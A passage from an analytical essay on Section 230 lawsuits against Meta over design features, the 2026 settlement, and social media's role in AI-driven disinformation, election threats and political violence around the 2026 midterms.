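Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar argument. When the states told her that Meta's algorithms did harm regardless of what they recommended, she replied that this only confirmed that the algorithms were "content-neutral", which under Ninth Circuit precedent favoured Section 230 protection. Arguing that the content of the posts doesn't matter therefore strengthens a state's case over design in Massachusetts but may weaken it in California.

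| Feature | Replacement suggested in the brief | Does Section 230 protect it? Federal district court, 2024 | Massachusetts high court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling and autoplay | A "next page" or play button | Yes | No |
| Notifications | Batches or quiet hours | Yes | No |
| Disappearing posts | Posts that last until a follower's next visit | Yes | No |
| Like counts | None specified | Yes | Not at issue |
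| Feed algorithms | Ranking by relevance or stated preference | Yes | No, but only unpredictable rewards were at issue |
| Filters that alter faces | Labels, warnings or withdrawal | No | Not at issue |
| Tools for limiting time | None specified | No | Not at issue |
| Multiple accounts | None specified | Not necessarily | Not at issue |

Both courts let the states sue over Meta's own statements about safety, which are the easiest claims to separate from users' speech.

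EPIC said in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) that the outcome was in line with what it and C4D had urged. The court's reasoning differed somewhat from theirs. The judges called the challenged features "publishing tools", distinguished them from Snap's speed filter, and declined to decide whether Meta's role as a product designer would have been enough to defeat Section 230. Massachusetts had not directly challenged ranking by predicted engagement. The ruling supports the claim that Meta can be liable for these features, but it doesn't adopt Eisenstat's view of platforms as products.

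Eric Goldman, a law professor and longtime defender of Section 230, thinks the court went much too far. He writes in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the law's use in Massachusetts. "Eliminates" is too strong, because the judges said that Section 230 still blocks any claim based on the content of users' posts, however a lawyer words it. That limit will be hard to apply, because many harms come from a feature and a post together, and trial judges will have to decide which one a complaint is really about.

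### The Ninth Circuit and the settlement

The Ninth Circuit heard the states' case in January 2026 and dismissed the appeals on 10 August without deciding which features Section 230 protects. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the judges held that the law gives companies "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", so Meta would have to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The Massachusetts court had taken the opposite view, so it could hear Meta's appeal early. The Ninth Circuit also dismissed the states' own appeals, which left in place Gonzalez Rogers's ruling protecting most of the features.

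The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that small services will now have to pay to fight lawsuits that Section 230 would eventually defeat, and that many will delete users' posts instead. This objection is serious because a volunteer forum can't afford years of litigation the way Meta can. The brief had already argued that courts can still dismiss weak claims early on other grounds, and that earlier rulings against internet companies had not destroyed web forums or rental sites. The second argument is only partly reassuring, since nobody knows how many forums, if any, never opened because of those rulings.

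Meanwhile, other cases had begun to test the design theory on evidence. MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026) reports that in February Gonzalez Rogers allowed a Kentucky school system's claims to go forward. She found evidence that defects encouraged compulsive use independently enough of content that Section 230 did not bar the claims. In March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children.

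The states' case went to trial in August and ended in its second week. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed to pay 47 states, including Massachusetts, over ten years. It also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit like counts. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), an independent auditor will assess the changes with "expansive access to information and resources".

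If the court approves the settlement, the states will get limits on notifications and like counts that the 2024 ruling had put out of their reach. But their case will end without an appeals court ruling on any of the features, and the terms Ortutay and Chan describe include no change to how Meta ranks its feeds.

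## AI, elections and political violence

Eisenstat's biggest worry about Meta is how it ranks posts. In PEN America's April 2024 interview, *These Disinformation Trends Worry Expert Yaël Eisenstat*, she distinguished two ways AI affects democracy. She had worried for years about recommender systems, which help spread harmful and divisive content. She called generative AI, which can fabricate such content, a newer challenge.

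A platform's ranking algorithm can decide whether an AI-generated fake reaches forty people or four million, and the same is true of a crude lie typed by hand. This is why Eisenstat wrote in *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy*, published in The Bulwark, that the reward of algorithmic virality matters far more than any one user's post.

The evidence on ranking is more mixed than she allows. She wrote that study after study had found hateful, false and extreme content outperforming balanced discussion, but Edelson's TikTok figures showed partisan posts getting fewer views than general news. In one of the 2020 election studies that Meta ran with academics, users who got a chronological feed for three months were no less polarised than users who kept the usual one. Meta's temporary changes to its algorithm complicate that result, and an average across thousands of users could hide a large effect on the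 very few who turn violent.

### A forecast about distrust

Eisenstat's main fear about generative AI in 2024 was that people's awareness of fakes would do more harm than the fakes themselves. Once people know that anyone can forge a voice or a photograph, she said, they might stop trusting even reliable information. One example in the interview was the public's suspicion of photographs of Catherine, Princess of Wales. The benefit politicians could gain from such doubt is known as the liar's dividend. A candidate caught on tape saying something horrible could call the recording fake, and some voters would remain unsure even after journalists authenticated it.

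Others predicted more direct damage. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and compares such claims with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. It concludes, as its title suggests, that there is no reason to panic yet. In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the* described 2024 as the election that was "supposed to be" the first AI election, and warned about the next one.

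Eisenstat was right not to base her case on persuasive fakes, but her forecast about distrust needs separate evidence. Fakes could fail to sway voters whether or not those voters had become more suspicious of genuine recordings. To test her forecast, researchers would have to measure over several years how often people reject authentic material and whether politicians protect themselves by calling it fake. She also said that trust was already at an all-time low, which makes it hard to attribute any further fall to AI.

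The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) that the 2026 midterms were the first American election with AI, including chatbots and image generators, built into every major social media platform. This blurs Eisenstat's distinction a little, because the companies that rank posts now also supply tools for making them. Evidence of the effect on voters is still thin. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), the tracking firm NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false midterm claims on 12 platforms by 26 October, but did not say that AI had produced them all.

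Two researchers at the International Panel on the Information Environment think that AI-written text is the larger danger. In June 2026, Hendrix summarised their advice, which is that people cope best with false content if they get context before they see it. This is in tension with Eisenstat's forecast, because warning people about fakes also makes them more aware of fakes. She saw a similar problem in journalism, where a reporter who writes that she can't verify a clip may teach readers to doubt everything else. Eisenstat admitted that she had no perfect answer.

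### The seven recommendations of 2024

In July 2020, Eisenstat and Kreiss convened experts on voting misinformation. *Additional Steps Platforms Can Take to Protect the Vote* (Kreiss and Eisenstat, 2020), a predecessor to Eisenstat's 2024 report on election violence, made four recommendations. Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss (2024) wrote in *Tech Platforms Must Do More to Avoid Contributing to Potential Political Violence* that platforms largely ignored these and similar proposals, and so helped create the context for the Capitol attack. They also cited a survey in which 38% of election officials had experienced "violent threats". Cybersecurity for Democracy describes the same survey more carefully, referring to threats, harassment or abuse.

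The new report first recommended preparation. In practice, a company would write out scenarios, such as a losing candidate rejecting the count while supporters organise online to surround a counting centre. It would decide in advance who may act, rehearse the response and consult outside experts. That takes staff, so the report also recommended enlarging the teams working on elections, moderation and violent extremism, and preventing outsourcing from slowing them down. Software can't do all of this work because extremists often use coded language, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) pointed out.

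Eisenstat and her co-authors also wanted an industry body, modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which companies could assess threats together. Without one, each company sees only the part of a plan that unfolds on its own service.

They wanted platforms to enforce election policies all year and apply them to every false claim about elections, including the 2020 election. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Threats to Election Workers* (2024) quotes their reason, which is that people who believe the last election was stolen are easier to rouse if they lose the next one. Platforms should treat threats against election workers as a form of violence, with a low threshold for acting on them.

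McCoy's research suggests that platforms could find many such messages. He and his co-authors ran nearly 600,000 tweets from the 2022 midterm season through software that identified who was named, estimated the hostility and grouped the accounts. More than 30% of the tweets aimed at Katie Hobbs, Arizona's chief election officer, and at people commenting on her posts fell into the most aggressive category. C4D concludes that platforms could detect this conduct in real time. But Hobbs was also running for governor, so some of the anger was aimed at her as a candidate. A platform would also still have to separate threats from crude political abuse.

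The recommendation to end exceptions for powerful users relates most closely to Eisenstat's own experience at Facebook, where she proposed a plan to catch ads that might suppress votes. Engineers across the company supported it. She wrote in The Bulwark that Zuckerberg made clear he would not fact-check candidates, even when their paid ads lied about voting. Under the 2024 proposal, a senator's post would face the same rules as anyone else's, and the platform would publicly explain any important decision about it.

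The remaining recommendation was to work with researchers, civil society and, where appropriate, government. Kreiss was hopeful about the recommendations. In CITAP's *Online Platforms & Political Violence* (2024), he said technology companies benefit from operating in stable democracies. By October 2026, he was working on the harder problem of what platforms should do when the state itself threatens democracy and cooperating with officials could make matters worse. Hendrix (2026) interviewed him and Lorcan Neill about this in *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework*.

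### What the 2026 report added

*Political Violence in the Digital Age*, a 26-page report by Eisenstat and Hendrix from June 2026, makes nine recommendations. Its summary repeats much of the earlier advice on threat assessment and equal enforcement, but is more specific in several places.

| Subject | 2024 recommendations in brief | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated deception | Not named | Platforms should define and enforce a public policy |
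| Viral posts in a crisis | Crisis planning in general | Temporarily slow inflammatory posts |
| People under threat | Policies on threats to election workers | Respond faster to users' reports, especially of imminent danger, and pay for the staff |
| Payment | Stop influential users profiting from harmful content | Nobody may earn money from content that incites violence |
| Recommender systems | Not named | Redesign them to reward divisive content less |

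A platform can slow the spread of a post by ranking it lower or by adding what Eisenstat calls friction, a small obstacle that gives the user a few seconds to think. In October 2020 Twitter prompted users to add a comment before they retweeted, and before they shared an article it asked whether they had read it. Eisenstat said her understanding was that these prompts slowed misinformation, and that Twitter stopped using them after the election because friction reduces engagement.

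Facebook also took emergency "break-glass" measures that year. Jackson writes in *As the Post-Election Looms, the Risk of Social Media-Facilitated Violence Has Grown* that the company never published the full list. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal*, written by independent researchers with unusual access to Facebook's 2020 data, reports that misinformation spread much less during periods of aggressive moderation around the election. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because the researchers could not rerun the election without the measures. However, slowing the spread of posts also delays true ones, including witnesses' warnings about an attack in progress.

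Ending payment for content is easier to defend than removing it, because the content stays up. But it is hard to decide which content should lose payment. Eisenstat and Hendrix would also cut off money for "election denialism", a category that partisans will dispute much more than incitement.

In both years Eisenstat complained that public attention had moved from social media to AI, even though platforms still carried the message to its audience. She is right about content that has to reach many people to have an effect, but her point is weaker for a chatbot that gives one voter the wrong polling date, because that error does harm even if nobody shares it.

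### Do platforms cause the violence?

Eisenstat and Hendrix argue that platforms help people recruit, spread incitement and organise, though they hold perpetrators responsible for their own actions and don't treat social media as the sole cause. They point to a "clear nexus" between social media use and recent attacks, including the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk and the arson at Governor Josh Shapiro's residence. Such a link is weak evidence on its own, since most young Americans use social media and very few of them attack anyone.

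The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, tried to measure what happens when a platform relaxes its moderation. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments on 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes in January 2025. Social Media Today reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000. Members of both parties were targets.

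Meta replied in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not increased during 2025. That could be true without contradicting CCDH, because threats are a separate category from hateful conduct and comments on 100 politicians are a tiny share of Facebook's content.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that Meta's changes caused the rise. Facebook users were also seeing more political content, as Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes. If that had doubled the number of comments, threats would have doubled even if the share of comments containing them stayed the same. Threats were also rising elsewhere. The Capitol Police recorded 54% more against members of Congress in 2025 than in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Nine Months After Charlie Kirk Was Executed on Stage*. The same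 percentage increase would have raised Facebook's 1,800 threats to about 2,800, well short of 7,600, though the police and Facebook figures measure different things.

ISD's *Tick Tock Traitor* found that inflammatory statements by officials themselves frequently prompted followers to threaten their opponents, and CCDH's second period covered the opening months of Trump's new term. But its first period included a presidential election, when one would also expect threats to be high. Some of the rise may also reflect comments that Meta would previously have deleted. In that case, Meta's changes would have contributed to the rise by leaving more threats visible, not necessarily by leading people to write more of them. A better study would follow the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules.

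An earlier count by the Anti-Defamation League has similar problems. JNS reports that antisemitic comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to 29.9, an increase of 360%, not the 500% that JNS states. The jump began on 4 February 2025, four weeks after Meta's announcement and the same day Trump proposed an American takeover of Gaza. Neither study examined whether anyone who wrote a threat later committed violence.

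### The free-speech objection

Botros (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg takes a cue from Elon Musk* that Zuckerberg justified the January 2025 changes by arguing that moderation had gone too far. Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, loosened its rules on subjects such as gender, and switched off many of the automated systems that looked for abuse. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

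When threats are rare, it is hard to filter them without also removing harmless comments. CCDH's 9,400 violent threats make up about 0.1% of the comments it studied. A filter that caught 95% of threats and wrongly removed 0.5% of other comments would, out of eight million comments, remove about 8,900 threats and 40,000 harmless comments. Human reviewers could restore many of the harmless comments, which is another argument for the staff Eisenstat wants.

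American law also protects much ugly speech from government restriction. Just Security explains that the exceptions include true threats, which express a genuine intent to harm a specific target, and incitement likely to produce imminent lawless action. One comment in the CCDH study, which said that Trump "deserves a bullet through his head", is vile but probably lawful. A private company may still delete it, which raises the free-speech worry that a few companies would decide what most people can say in public.

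Eisenstat replied in The Bulwark that Zuckerberg was appeasing Trump in return for help against foreign regulators. Trump had pressured Zuckerberg by threatening him with life in prison, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. But even if Zuckerberg's motive was bad, his argument could still be sound, and Eisenstat's charge does not address the problem of wrongful removals.

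Her better reply is that the dispute over fact-checking hides what Meta itself chooses to amplify. She conceded that fact-checks rarely change the minds of people whom a false post has already influenced. Meta could stop promoting such a post without deleting it, so its author could still speak. This answers much of the censorship objection. Yet she objects to owners' unchecked power to tune their algorithms, and her recommendations ask them to tune those algorithms differently. That would be safe only with outside scrutiny, which is why data access and legal responsibility matter so much to her argument.

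Strict moderation can also move extremists instead of stopping them. *Digital Aftershocks* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that violent Islamist groups, which platforms police more strictly than domestic extremists, had migrated to decentralised services while still spreading symbolic propaganda elsewhere. The groups probably reach fewer people on the decentralised services, but they are harder to monitor there.

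Some defenders of free speech want platforms to moderate content. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that perfect moderation at scale is impossible, but that powerful platforms must still try to get reasonably close, above all when people need good information to vote.

### Before and after the 2026 midterms

In June 2026 Eisenstat and Hendrix predicted that platforms would prepare less than they had for the 2020 or 2024 elections. ISD's October assessment of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok largely supports that prediction. ISD found that companies had cut back fact-checking and their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and deception, and were relying more on users and automated systems. It accepted that users and automated systems can work at greater scale, but said that relying on them in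 a fast-moving election was an "untested proposition". Companies had also disclosed little about how far AI had replaced human oversight.

TikTok published an election plan that stressed its security and reliability (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*), but politicians remained concerned about the industry. In August, 19 members of Congress called Meta's safeguards inadequate (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards*). In October, senior Democrats urged social media companies and AI developers to do more about false voting information and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

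X relied on Community Notes, the system that Meta copied. Users propose a correction, and others who have disagreed about related notes in the past rate whether it helps. The journalist Will Oremus, quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026), called the idea clever, but also described X as the place where Trump's supporters go to hunt for voter fraud. Requiring agreement between opponents is a sensible safeguard against biased corrections, but that agreement is hardest to get when one side badly wants to believe a claim. A rumour about a vote count can also have its effect within hours.

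*Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher) reports CCDH's finding that violent threats and wishes of harm on X rose fivefold as the vote approached, in replies to ten candidates in close races. Musk had bought X four years earlier, so the election is a likelier trigger for the sudden rise than his takeover. The day after the Democrats won, Facebook users shared an image of a sniper with the caption "Vote from the rooftops". In 2020, Twitter dropped its retweet prompts after the election, and the attack on the Capitol came two months after the vote.
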